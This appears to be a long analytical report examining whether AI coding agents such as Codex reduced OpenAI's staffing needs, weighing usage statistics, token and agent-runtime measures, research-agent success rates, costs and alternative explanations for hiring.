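Codex was producing code faster than the engineers could test it, so human attention became the limit, and they gave Codex access to the browser and the logs. Codex also copied bad patterns along with good ones, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up. The team then wrote down rules for good code and had agents check regularly for violations. People can approve most of the resulting corrections in under a minute.

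The next limit was the number of agents one person could supervise. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report in *Codex 编排的开源规范*, a follow-up to the experiment, that most engineers could manage only three to five Codex sessions before switching between them became difficult. Their solution was Symphony, a system that assigns an agent to every open task on a project board and leaves people to review the results. Some teams merged six times as many pull requests in their first three weeks with it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear*. But according to the same article, each change seems to take less effort when no person has to direct the work. Teams may therefore try changes they would once have skipped, so the additional changes are probably worth less on average.

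Lopopolo warns that other projects should not expect the same results without a similar investment, and that nobody knows how coherent such a codebase will remain over several years. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's software development website, says that a harness can capture only part of what an experienced developer knows, and that it should direct human effort to where it matters most, not necessarily eliminate it.

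### Output per engineer

Lopopolo gives an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. At that rate, 1,500 pull requests would take about 429 engineer-days. Five months contain about 107 working days, so the average team size would have been four, which is plausible for a group that grew from three to seven.

On that basis, each engineer produced about 2,300 lines of code a day, and the average pull request added about 670 lines to the finished repository. If engineers worked eight-hour days, 3.5 pull requests a day works out to almost two hours and 20 minutes of an engineer's time for each one. Agents did all the programming, but each change still took substantial human time, including time spent improving the harness.

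The team estimates that it needed about a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken. If so, the project would otherwise have required about 4,290 engineer-days, or 40 engineers for five months. Each engineer would have had to write about 230 lines a day, which is very fast for tested software. A team working by hand would more likely have built a smaller product. The million lines also include documentation and internal tools, and Codex sometimes wrote its own version of code that engineers would normally take from a public library. The tenfold figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people OpenAI avoided hiring.

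Lopopolo also reports that output per engineer rose as the team grew to seven. This is surprising given Brooks's law, and it weakens the case that agents work best with very few people. Improvements to the models and the harness over the same months could explain the rise.

### How much of OpenAI's code Codex writes

In the first half of 2025, Altman told a Sequoia Capital audience that he did not know how much of OpenAI's code was written by AI, and called counting lines an "insane" way to measure it. In later statements, the company mostly counted users and pull requests. On 6 October 2025, OpenAI's *Codex is now generally available* (2025) reported that nearly all of its engineers used Codex, up from just over half in July, and that they merged 70% more pull requests per week.

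OpenAI did not say what baseline it used for the 70% figure. If it compared Codex users with colleagues who did not use Codex, the figure could overstate the tool's effect, because the most productive engineers may have adopted it first. Agents may also inflate the figure by encouraging engineers to split their work into smaller pull requests.

Altman announced the same month that Codex users wrote "almost all new code" at OpenAI, according to techyes' *Sam altman almost all new code written at openai today is written*. If nearly every engineer uses Codex, this would be true even if they typed most of the code themselves, so it doesn't show how much of the code Codex wrote.

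Two months later, Brockman described a much larger change, saying that coding agents went from writing 20% of "your code" to 80% during December (JBizNews' *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%*). He seems to have been describing programmers' experience in general, not a measured share of OpenAI's code. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%* (2026) adds that OpenAI still makes a person responsible for all the code it merges. The only precise share for a whole OpenAI repository is the 100% in Lopopolo's experiment, which the experiment's rules required.

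Early in 2026, Brockman told staff to make agents their first tool for technical work. VentureBeat reported that around then, 95% of OpenAI's engineers already used Codex, which reviewed every pull request before it was merged. The instruction could therefore add few users, but it could change how much of their work they gave to agents.

Brockman's instruction to employees to use agents also makes OpenAI's usage figures weaker evidence that agents are useful. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that Codex use within OpenAI was nearly universal. The Next Web objected that the paper did not address whether the company encouraged this use. Brockman's instruction suggests that it did.

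By July 2026, the technology publication Every was reporting that OpenAI's engineers could ship code 10 or even 100 times faster than before AI. OpenAI's own figure was a 70% increase, or 1.7 times. Models improved a lot between the two statements, but Every gives no measurement to support its figures.

The best outside check comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studied 41 core contributors to the public part of Codex's code. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged pull request. Epoch AI then added up the estimates for each day a contributor worked on the code.

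| Quarter | Days with at least 12 hours' worth of work | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The sharp rise at the start of 2026 fits Brockman's account of a change in December, but a tenfold increase was probably not typical even among the people who make Codex. An engineer who worked ten times as fast would do 80 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day. On about three-quarters of the days in the latest quarter, contributors produced less than 12 hours' worth. These totals may be too low, because contributors may also have worked outside the public repository. But Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built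 it differently.

### From small teams to a smaller company

The four projects involved about 30 people at their largest, or less than 1% of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees in March 2026. All four are successes that the company or its staff chose to publicise, and the company sells Codex, which gets much of the credit. OpenAI has not published a comparable account of a small team that missed its deadline or had to call in more engineers.

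New projects also avoid the difficulties of old code. In passages quoted by Willison, French-Owen described an uneven shared codebase where no style rules applied everywhere and much of the code assumed that products work through chat messages. Lopopolo's team found that Codex copies the patterns it finds, so an agent working in that codebase would have had many inconsistent examples to follow.

Agents can still be useful on established systems. Tang's team used Codex to move 90,000 tables and 600 petabytes of data from one cloud provider to another in two months, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*. But ByteByteGo does not say how many people worked on the move, so output per engineer is unknown. Moving tables is also repetitive, and engineers can check the result by comparing the copies with the originals, while a team adding a feature to an old product often has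 no such test.

If projects need smaller teams, the engineers freed up can work on new projects. For example, 600 engineers can staff 50 projects in teams of 12, or 150 projects in teams of four. With that change in team size, OpenAI would need fewer engineers only if it started fewer than 100 new projects. Engineers are also only part of the workforce. If they make up half of it, halving every engineering team without starting new projects would reduce total staff by a quarter.

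Small teams also tend to grow when their products succeed. Seventeen people built the first Codex release. By the time the newsletter Engineering Leadership described the team, it had grown to around 40 people and was also responsible for an app, code editor extensions and the open-source agent. Lopopolo's group more than doubled in five months. These teams may still be smaller than they would have been without AI, but the size of the team that built a product's first version is a poor guide to how many people the product will need later.

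The figure of 40 appears to be the only published size for a permanent engineering team at OpenAI. No public data show the company's typical team size, whether it has fallen since Codex became common, or how many people report to each manager. Small teams can require more managers. A thousand engineers need 200 managers if each supervises five people, but only 100 if each supervises ten. OpenAI could use fewer engineers on each project but need more managers, which would offset part of the reduction, unless one manager ran several teams.

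OpenAI kept growing while these teams worked. Its data platform had more than 3,500 internal users in January 2026, according to Xu and colleagues, and *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (sahilds1, 2026) reports 5,500 by early June. Wider use among existing staff could explain only part of the increase, because OpenAI had about 4,200 employees in late January. If all the users were employees, the company had at least 5,500 by June, slightly more than it needed at that point to be on course for 8,000 by the end of the year. Any contractors among the users would lower that estimate.

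Tang told VentureBeat in early 2026 that OpenAI had 5,000 employees, somewhat more than the Financial Times reported in March. Asked whether faster work worried colleagues after layoffs at other companies, Tang said that OpenAI could now do much more, but that this "still doesn't match our ambitions, not even one bit".

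## How AI tools spread through OpenAI's departments

To run with far fewer employees overall, OpenAI would have to save labour outside engineering too, in departments such as sales, finance, legal and support. The most detailed evidence on AI use in those departments is a June 2026 paper by Johnston and colleagues, published with a shorter post, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). The paper uses ChatGPT and Codex records up to 11 June to compare OpenAI's workers with people at customer organisations and people with personal accounts.

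### How the study measured use

The main measure is Codex's share of the output tokens a person generates on Codex and ChatGPT over 28 days. Someone who generates 8,000 tokens on Codex and 2,000 on ChatGPT has a share of 80%. The measure excludes people who used neither product in that period.

The researchers took the job functions of OpenAI's workers from internal records. For customers' employees they had only job titles, so they used a small OpenAI model to infer each person's department and seniority. They could study Codex requests without reading them because another AI classifier sorted the requests into tasks by the result the user wanted. "Data analysis", for example, includes both retrieving figures and cleaning up a dataset.

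A third classifier labelled Codex users as developers, general knowledge workers or personal users, based on their most common kind of request over 30 days. In a small sample of employees, it labelled more than 90% of engineers as developers and more than 90% of sales staff as general knowledge workers.

The study also estimated how long an experienced person would need to complete each request, but only for a 0.1% sample of personal accounts. The share of those users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Because the sample did not include OpenAI work accounts, the figure does not measure how much work OpenAI's staff delegate.

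### From engineering to legal and recruiting

Until the end of August 2025, Codex accounted for less than 10% of the average OpenAI worker's tokens. Engineers switched first, and by December the average engineer had moved most of their use to Codex. In January 2026, Codex's share in legal and recruiting was still close to zero. It reached about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month. By June, Codex produced more than 85% of the average worker's output tokens.

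| Department | Codex became the main AI tool | Codex share for the average worker, June 2026 | Growth in median output tokens since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | By December 2025 | 99% | 27-fold |
| Research | Around the end of 2025 | No exact figure | 56-fold |
| Customer support | No exact date | No exact figure | 32-fold |
| Legal | Around April 2026 | More than 85% | 13-fold |
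| Recruiting | Around April 2026 | More than 85% | At least 10-fold |
| Finance | Around April 2026 | No exact figure | At least 10-fold |

Drew Johnston, the paper's lead author, discussed the late but rapid switch at an OpenAI event in July. According to OpenAI's transcript, he said Codex had long been able to do much of this work. He said the later departments needed an enthusiastic colleague and a willingness to rethink their routines and write down knowledge that people had kept in their heads.

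Johnston and colleagues note that the switch coincided with a company campaign to adopt Codex, which included training sessions and regular feedback. The Next Web's complaint that the paper did not address encouragement is only partly fair, because the paper mentions the campaign but does not separate its effect from the usefulness of the tool. Lawyers and recruiters began to rely on Codex in the same month that Altman told Collison it was still far from where he wanted it to be for work other than coding.

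### Why the company-wide share is 99.8%

Codex accounted for 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's workers generated in June, but the post gives a figure of "more than 85%" for the average worker. Both can be true because the average counts every worker equally, while the company-wide share gives more weight to people who generate more tokens.

Suppose an engineer generates 10 million tokens on Codex and 10,000 on ChatGPT, while a recruiter generates 60,000 on Codex and 20,000 on ChatGPT. Their Codex shares are 99.9% and 75%, which average about 87%. Together, however, they generated 10.06 million of their 10.09 million tokens on Codex, or 99.7%, because the engineer generated nearly all of the tokens.

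The difference is even larger at OpenAI's customers. Codex produced 17.6% of all output tokens in their legal roles but only 1.9% of the average legal user's, because a few people used it heavily and most did not use it at all. The per-user average is therefore a better measure of how widely a tool has spread through a department. The 99.8% mainly reflects how many more tokens an agent generates than a chatbot.

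### Why tokens do not measure labour saved

The growth figures in the table compare token use by the median worker in each department on 1 November 2025 and 11 June 2026. The median researcher's token use rose 56-fold between those dates, but their work did not increase by the same factor, so token use does not measure labour.

Much of the increase comes from the switch to agents. Suppose a lawyer used to have ChatGPT summarise a contract in 500 tokens, then spent an hour writing a memo. Codex might instead read the related files, draft the memo and check it against the contract, generating 6,500 tokens. If the lawyer then needs 45 minutes to correct the draft, token use rises 13-fold but the lawyer saves only 15 minutes. Token counts also include failed attempts and tasks that nobody would have done without AI.

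OpenAI's staff also have no limit on how much AI they can use. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said in August that a "brief craze" for "tokenmaxxing" had passed. In *What building an AI-native finance function taught me* (2026), she wrote that using more tokens "doesn't tell you much". She would rather ask whether the AI completed useful work, whether the result was good enough, whether it led to faster or better decisions, and what it cost, including employees' time spent on review and rework. OpenAI has not published answers to these questions for each department. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) uses tokens per user only as a proxy for how deeply companies use AI.

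Running time is a little better as a measure of work, but it has similar problems. On 11 June the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, or roughly three agents running around the clock. During the preceding week, 28.6% of OpenAI's users had at least five agents running at once. OpenAI said that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, or about 25 hours of agent time, for every human workday. But an agent might do a person's daily work in ten minutes or spend three hours on something useless, so its running time cannot be converted directly into jobs.

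All six of the study's authors work for OpenAI, two of them as contractors, and Friar was among the company staff who reviewed the paper. OpenAI sells Codex and benefits if other companies conclude that they should use it as heavily as OpenAI does. OpenAI can presumably count its own tokens correctly, so the conflict of interest matters more for what it chose to measure. The Next Web pointed out that no independent party had verified the usage figures. The paper has no data on OpenAI's hiring, its headcount or the hours its employees saved.

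Another OpenAI study, published in August, found no correlation between customers' AI use and their revenue per employee, Fortune (2026) reported. Revenue per employee also depends on prices and industry, so AI could still have saved labour at some of those companies. But heavy use alone does not show that a company needs fewer people.

### Coding by people who are not engineers

More than a quarter of the output tokens that OpenAI's business staff generated with Codex were for engineering or coding, according to the post. Programming can generate a lot of tokens, so it may have made up a smaller share of their requests or time.

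This could still reduce demand for specialists. A sales manager who wants to know why a campaign failed would normally ask an analyst to find the data and build a report. With an agent connected to the sales systems, the manager can ask it for the report instead. If ten managers each stop sending analysts four hours of requests a week, the analysts have 40 fewer hours of work, the equivalent of one full-time job. The company could then hire one fewer analyst or give the analysts other work.

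Ken Claassen, who helps lead the team that finds and contacts potential customers, described something close to this at the July event. He said his work would typically require a data analyst, a systems specialist and an operations person, but with Codex he had done it mostly alone for about a year. Codex prepares a performance report every Monday, assigns potential customers to salespeople and drafts series of sales emails in about five minutes. This is the best account of OpenAI avoiding support hires, but it doesn't show that Codex made three hires unnecessary, because such specialists usually support several managers and OpenAI might never have given Claassen three of his own.

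The agents also need specialists to set them up. Melanie Appleby, a data scientist, showed how Codex drafts a weekly report on the company's main metrics, a task that can otherwise take one or two days even with AI help. Her team first had to write instructions on how to define each metric and which datasets to trust. Appleby still checks the numbers and decides whether Codex's explanation makes sense.

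Other employees used Codex to do some tasks better than they otherwise would have. The economic research team received about 500 proposals from outside researchers in one enormous spreadsheet. The team's chief of staff, who had no programming experience, used Codex to turn it into a website where colleagues could read and rate the proposals. Johnston said the team would otherwise have struggled through with the spreadsheet, so the website saved reviewers' time without replacing a request to an engineer. Friar similarly describes a finance employee who had never coded but built a tool that turns monthly advertising forecasts into weekly and daily plans.

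### Tools for sales, contracts and support

OpenAI built AI tools for its business teams before most of those teams adopted Codex. *Building OpenAI with OpenAI* (Lionetti, 2025) introduced five of these tools in September 2025, covering sales, contracts and customer support. The articles about them were partly advertising, since each ended by inviting readers to use ChatGPT in their own business. They gave few details of how OpenAI measured the benefits.

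One tool briefs salespeople before each meeting and answers their questions about products. OpenAI (2025) reported that salespeople had often spent an hour preparing for a half-hour call, and that the tool made them 20% more productive, or about one extra day a week. Yet the sales and customer teams had tripled in size in less than a year. If a team of 100 tripled and became 20% more productive, its 300 members could do the work of 360. The company would have hired 200 people and avoided hiring another 60. That fits Altman's statement only if he meant that OpenAI would have fewer employees than it would have had without AI.

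A second sales tool answers companies that ask about buying ChatGPT. OpenAI was receiving thousands of these enquiries a month and could talk to only a small fraction of the senders. Salespeople corrected the tool's draft replies, and the accuracy of its first emails rose from 60% to more than 98% within weeks, according to OpenAI (2025). The company said that "hiring linearly wasn't sustainable". However, many of these companies had previously received only an automatic message telling them to sign up online, so the tool was largely doing work that nobody had done before. It also passes promising buyers to salespeople, which could increase the number of salespeople OpenAI needs.

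The strongest evidence that AI tools let OpenAI avoid hiring comes from contract review. Finance staff used to read each customer contract and type its dates and billing terms into a spreadsheet. An AI tool now extracts these terms overnight and marks unusual ones for people to check. OpenAI (2025) said the tool had cut review time in half. While the team still reviewed contracts manually, its workload grew from hundreds a month to more than a thousand, and it hired only one person (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI built the tool because of this growth, so the growth does not show what the tool achieved.

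By May 2026, however, the finance team had used Codex to process five times as many contracts without growing, according to OpenAI (2026). If each contract had still taken as much work as before, a team of six, for example, would have had to grow to 30. OpenAI did not give the team's size or the starting date of the comparison, and standard contracts might have become quicker to review even without Codex.

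The finance department also uses AI to draft answers to investors' questions. Friar wrote that it produces a strong first draft in seconds, a task that once took hours and sometimes continued overnight. The team used it for more than 200 exchanges with investors during a recent fundraising round, and employees still check every answer. Friar's larger goals are to keep the accounts continuously up to date and to automate forecasting, but the department had reached neither by August.

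In customer support, OpenAI wanted representatives to spend less time answering routine requests and more time improving the AI that answers them. OpenAI (2025) reported that representatives flag bad replies, suggest tests and build small automations, but did not say how many it employed. By July 2026, AI was resolving 75% of the issues on OpenAI's English-language phone line without human help. OpenAI (2026), which announced the same technology as a product for other companies, reported that the share passed to people had fallen by 15 percentage points in ten days.

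If the share of calls answered by people fell to the current 25%, it started at 40%, so people were answering about three-eighths fewer calls for the same total volume. That is a large reduction on one phone line, but OpenAI did not say how many people call, or how many employees and contractors answer them. If the number of calls quadrupled, answering 25% of them would take as many people as answering every call did before.

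### Staffing in the departments

OpenAI has not reported that any department shrank or stopped hiring because of AI, and there is no good outside evidence that one did. Friar said in a webcast that the finance department was small when she arrived in 2024 and had about 200 people by June 2026. It was still recruiting. That month, Friar said that not knowing AI tools such as Codex had become a dealbreaker for finance candidates (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI CFO*). The recruiting department was also looking for more recruiters at the time, even though most of its AI use had moved to Codex.

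There are no usable figures for customer support or legal. Support is the department most likely to have needed fewer people than expected, because AI can handle many of its cases from start to finish. But if OpenAI mostly uses outside firms for support, any reduction might not appear in its own headcount.

OpenAI reorganised some specialist teams in 2026. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophic harm, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In November OpenAI disbanded its robotics team as its general-purpose models began to run robots, but it moved the researchers to other teams, according to Shao (2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*).

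## AI agents in the research organisation

OpenAI has published more about agents in its research organisation, which develops its models, than in any other department. The main source, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, covers how long researchers' agents run, how much inference they use, which tasks they handle and how often they succeed. OpenAI presented the figures as a report on its progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The post refers to this only as "RSI", and Willison (2026) complained that OpenAI never spelled out the abbreviation.

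OpenAI used "researcher" to mean anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its figures cover most but not all of their use of coding agents, because the tools were changing quickly.

At the start of 2026 the median researcher made only modest use of agents. Johnston and colleagues found that the median researcher's token use rose 56-fold between November and June. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. Until June, the research organisation's agents together ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

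OpenAI published an update, *Research acceleration* (2026), on 18 November, this time subtitled "The jagged frontier". According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day in October, and the median researcher's daily use had reached $2,400.

### What 3.1 agent-workdays means

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 hours. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the total includes the running time of parallel agents and of subagents, which are helpers an agent starts by itself.

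Suppose a researcher works for eight hours and starts three agents:

- The first watches a training run for eight hours.
- The second spends six hours writing code for an experiment.
- The third looks for a bug for five hours and starts two subagents, which run for three hours each.

The agents run for 8 + 6 + 5 + 3 + 3 = 25 hours, or about 3.1 agent-workdays, but the researcher would not have needed 25 hours to do the same work. Watching the training run might have meant looking at a graph for five minutes every half hour, or 80 minutes. If the code would have taken four hours to write by hand, and the researcher spends an hour describing and correcting it, the second agent saves three hours. If the third agent never finds the bug and the researcher wastes 20 minutes on its wrong explanation, the total saving is four hours, so in this example 3.1 agent-workdays replace half a human workday.

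Agents also run at night, so one that never stops completes three agent-workdays every 24 hours. If OpenAI's researchers work 40 hours a week and their agents run on all seven days, August's ratio of 3.1 means 124 agent-hours per person per week. A single agent left on all week would run for 168 hours, enough for any researcher to exceed that ratio.

The ratio is also an average, so a few heavy users can raise it a lot. If eight people in a group of ten each use eight agent-hours a day and the other two each use 92, the group averages 24.8. But heavy use was fairly widespread by October. On a typical day, over two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents working at once at their busiest moment.

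Several commentators warned against reading the August figure as a threefold gain in productivity. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, pointed out that running time does not measure discoveries, successful experiments or improvements to models. The investor Tomasz Tunguz wrote that a finance chief would call the extra agent time paying for a second and third shift, and that much of their output is scrap. OpenAI itself said that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research, but that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of activity.

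### How many colleagues the agents are worth

The November update also included a survey that comes much closer to measuring agents in terms of staff. OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team they would hypothetically give up to use frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%.

If six people with agents can do at least as much as ten without, each person gets at least 1.67 times as much done (10 ÷ 6). On that estimate, the 5.7 agent-workdays run for each researcher in October added about as much as two-thirds of a colleague. This is a large gain, but far smaller than the running time might suggest.

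It is also only an opinion about a hypothetical choice. Researchers who have organised their work around agents would find it hard to give them up suddenly, but might need them less after a few months of readjustment. Some may have imagined losing the colleagues they valued least. A team can also do without some people, such as those who train new staff, for three months but not for three years.

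Even if the estimate is right, it does not imply that the research organisation should shrink. If its work doubled, it would need about 20% more people (2 ÷ 1.67 ≈ 1.2).

### The price of agents and the price of researchers

The table converts the daily figures into annual amounts, which are easier to compare with salaries. It gives totals for both 250 working days and a full year, since researchers' agents may also run at weekends.

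| Researcher | Use per day at API prices | Over 250 days | Over 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, mid-August | $600 | $150,000 | $219,000 |
| 90th percentile, mid-August | $7,000 | $1.75 million | $2.56 million |
| Median, October | $2,400 | $600,000 | $876,000 |

OpenAI reportedly offered one engineer $935,000 a year. Over 250 days, the median researcher's agents would cost 16% of that at the August rate and 64% at the October rate. The 90th-percentile researcher's agents would cost almost twice the engineer's offer at the August rate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day, or $5.75 million over 250 days.

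These figures use API prices, which presumably include a profit margin, while OpenAI pays only for the chips and electricity. But a chip that runs a researcher's agent cannot serve a customer at the same time, so when computing power is scarce, the revenue OpenAI gives up could be close to the API price.

In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Luke Emberson estimated for Epoch AI how fast the value of researchers' use had been rising. The median researcher's use rose from $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October, which fits that pace. Such growth can't last long, because another year of it would bring the figure to almost $10 million a day.

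Spending on this scale gives OpenAI a possible reason to hire fewer people. At API prices, the $935,000 for one more engineer would pay for six researchers' agents at the August rate. No published source shows OpenAI choosing agents over new hires, and it could equally decide to hire more people who use this much computing power well.

### What agents do in research

To see what its researchers were delegating to agents, OpenAI sorted the agents' output tokens by task, using a list from Epoch AI. The list divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them.

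In January, most of the tokens were used for code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small share. By itself, this is weak evidence that people still direct the research, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also said directly that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

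Researchers interviewed for the November update criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they said Codex had helped produce important insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

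Researchers were also contributing code faster and running more experiments. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, even though the company had paused some training that summer after a security incident (Fortune, 2026). The increase coincided with wider use of Codex, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown significantly. More computing power can let researchers run more experiments even without agents.

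### How often agents succeed

OpenAI used another AI agent to judge whether researchers' agents had completed their tasks, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

The November figures count only tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in.

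| Time a person would need | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

With improvements like these, the net labour saved can grow faster than the success rate, because people have to describe and check every task, including the failures. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks that would take six hours each, and spend half an hour describing and checking each one. At the March success rate, agents complete 13 tasks and save 78 hours, but the researchers spend 50 hours on supervision, so the net saving is 28 hours. At the October rate, agents complete 35 tasks and save 210 hours, so the net saving is 160 hours. The net saving grows almost sixfold while the success rate grows 2.7-fold. This calculation assumes that failed attempts are worthless, but a researcher can often finish a half-done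 task.

Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to keep for themselves, rather than from better models. The Rundown AI noted that the mix of delegated tasks changed between March and October. The September analysis also excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes, which makes agents look more reliable than they are if they do worst on tasks that are hard to check.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems, which run finished models. A company with agents like these could ask fewer people to watch training runs overnight but would still need engineers for its most difficult software.

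### Fewer requests for human help

The best evidence of agents replacing work inside OpenAI comes from technical support. Researchers ask other teams for help when an experiment crashes or a system behaves strangely. OpenAI counted new posts per day in one of the main internal channels for these requests, and the number fell in 2026. As far as OpenAI knew, the questions had not moved to another channel where people answer them.

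Several teams also used to hold office hours where researchers could get in-person help with their experiments. Attendance fell at more than one team's sessions, and one team stopped holding them and used the time for other improvements to OpenAI's systems.

This is stronger evidence than running time or tokens because it shows that employees stopped asking their colleagues for help they used to need. Better documentation or more stable software could also have reduced the number of questions. But in a later essay, OpenAI attributed at least some of the change to agents, reporting that they were resolving infrastructure problems that had once needed specialist support.

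The number of jobs affected could still be very small. If four engineers each spent two hours a week at the sessions that ended, the team gained eight hours a week, or one working day. OpenAI did not report any job losses or cancelled vacancies.

Agents might have a larger effect on hiring than on job cuts. If the research staff grew by 50% while each person asked support engineers half as many questions, the total number of questions would fall by 25%. Without agents, OpenAI might have needed 50% more support engineers to keep up. It would then have avoided hiring them without dismissing anybody, which is what Altman said he wanted. But OpenAI has not published the staffing figures that could confirm this.

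### The automated research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and in the September post it announced that it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI wants this system to work under human supervision to advance deep learning, the technique behind its models, and alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

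OpenAI's definition of an intern sets no minimum success rate. In October agents still completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, and a task of a few days is several times longer. OpenAI could meet its definition if people stepped in to help, or if agents completed the longest tasks only occasionally. Reaching the goal would therefore mean that agents can do some of an intern's work, but not that OpenAI could replace an intern with an agent with the same results.

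OpenAI was also still hiring human interns. An intern who becomes a researcher can eventually choose projects and manage other people, parts of the job that agents had barely begun to do by August.

The 2028 goal would matter much more for staffing, because an automated researcher could take over work that OpenAI's most expensive employees now do. Meeting the goal depends partly on safety. OpenAI said it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it would slow or stop development if it could not control the risks. On the day of the September post, its chief scientist wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

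### Outside checks on faster research

OpenAI has the same conflict of interest in these figures as in its study of Codex use. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, had warned in July that reports of AI's contributions to research favour successes and are therefore hard to generalise. METR also explained that the results are hard to measure, because faster improvement in models may reflect a mix of contributions from AI, human researchers and additional computing power that has to be separated, and because an improvement becomes visible only once a model has it.

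METR has attempted such an assessment at Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI cautioned that this was not a controlled experiment and that Anthropic had redacted much of the most informative evidence.

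If AI is having a similar effect at OpenAI, agents may plausibly be speeding up its research and not merely running for longer. But faster progress could just as easily make a company want more researchers as fewer. Zach Mink argued in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access to new models and large inference budgets could help the leading labs pull further ahead. A company in that position has a strong reason to spend more on research while the advantage lasts.

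### Research hiring

Limited computing power is a more convincing reason for slower research hiring than the automation of whole jobs. OpenAI called computing power a constraint on progress that may become more important as agents remove other bottlenecks. Suppose its chips can run 1,000 experiments a week. If each researcher can prepare five a week, 200 researchers are enough to keep the chips busy. If agents let each researcher prepare ten, 100 are enough, even though agents cannot do any researcher's whole job. OpenAI could keep all 200 busy by doubling its computing power, or by having them spend longer choosing and analysing experiments.

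OpenAI nevertheless seems to have kept recruiting researchers in 2026, judging by its March plan, its June advertisement for a research recruiter and candidates' accounts of their interviews. It was still advertising for safety and alignment researchers in late August, shortly after agent time reached three times human working time.

None of this shows how fast the research organisation was growing. OpenAI has not published its headcount, how many researchers it hired in 2026, or how many it had planned to hire before agents became so common.

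## Competing explanations for OpenAI's hiring decisions

AI agents are only one possible reason for OpenAI's hiring decisions in 2026. The company also needed cash for computing, was losing business customers to Anthropic and had closed several products. Each would affect headcount differently.

| Explanation | Expected effect on headcount | More specific sign |
|---|---|---|
| AI raises output per employee | Down if there is little extra work worth doing, up if there is a lot | Slower hiring where agents work best |
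| Computing needs the cash | Down when money is short | Hiring speeds up after fundraising |
| Competition for business customers | Up | Growth in sales and deployment staff |
| Fewer products | Flat or slightly down | Staff move to the remaining products |

All four could be partly true, and some of them push in opposite directions, so a single total for headcount can't separate them.

### How higher productivity can raise hiring

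The Jevons paradox, which came up at Altman's town hall, can also apply to a company's own staff. When employees produce more, each piece of work costs less, so the company may take on work it used to turn down.

Suppose an employee costs $600,000 a year and can set up a software product for 10 customers in that time. Each customer then costs $60,000 to serve, so the company accepts only customers who bring in more than that. It has 1,000 of them and employs 100 people. AI then lets each employee serve 15 customers, which cuts the cost to $40,000 each. Customers worth between $40,000 and $60,000 are now profitable too, and the effect on staff depends on how many of them exist:

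- If there are 200, the company serves 1,200 customers and needs 80 employees (1,200 ÷ 15), so its staff falls by 20%.
- If there are 1,400, it serves 2,400 customers and needs 160 employees, so its staff rises by 60%.

The break-even point is 500 extra customers. In the second case, AI makes another employee more valuable. Someone who served 10 customers worth $50,000 each would have brought in $500,000, less than the cost of employing them. With AI, they serve 15 customers and bring in $750,000.

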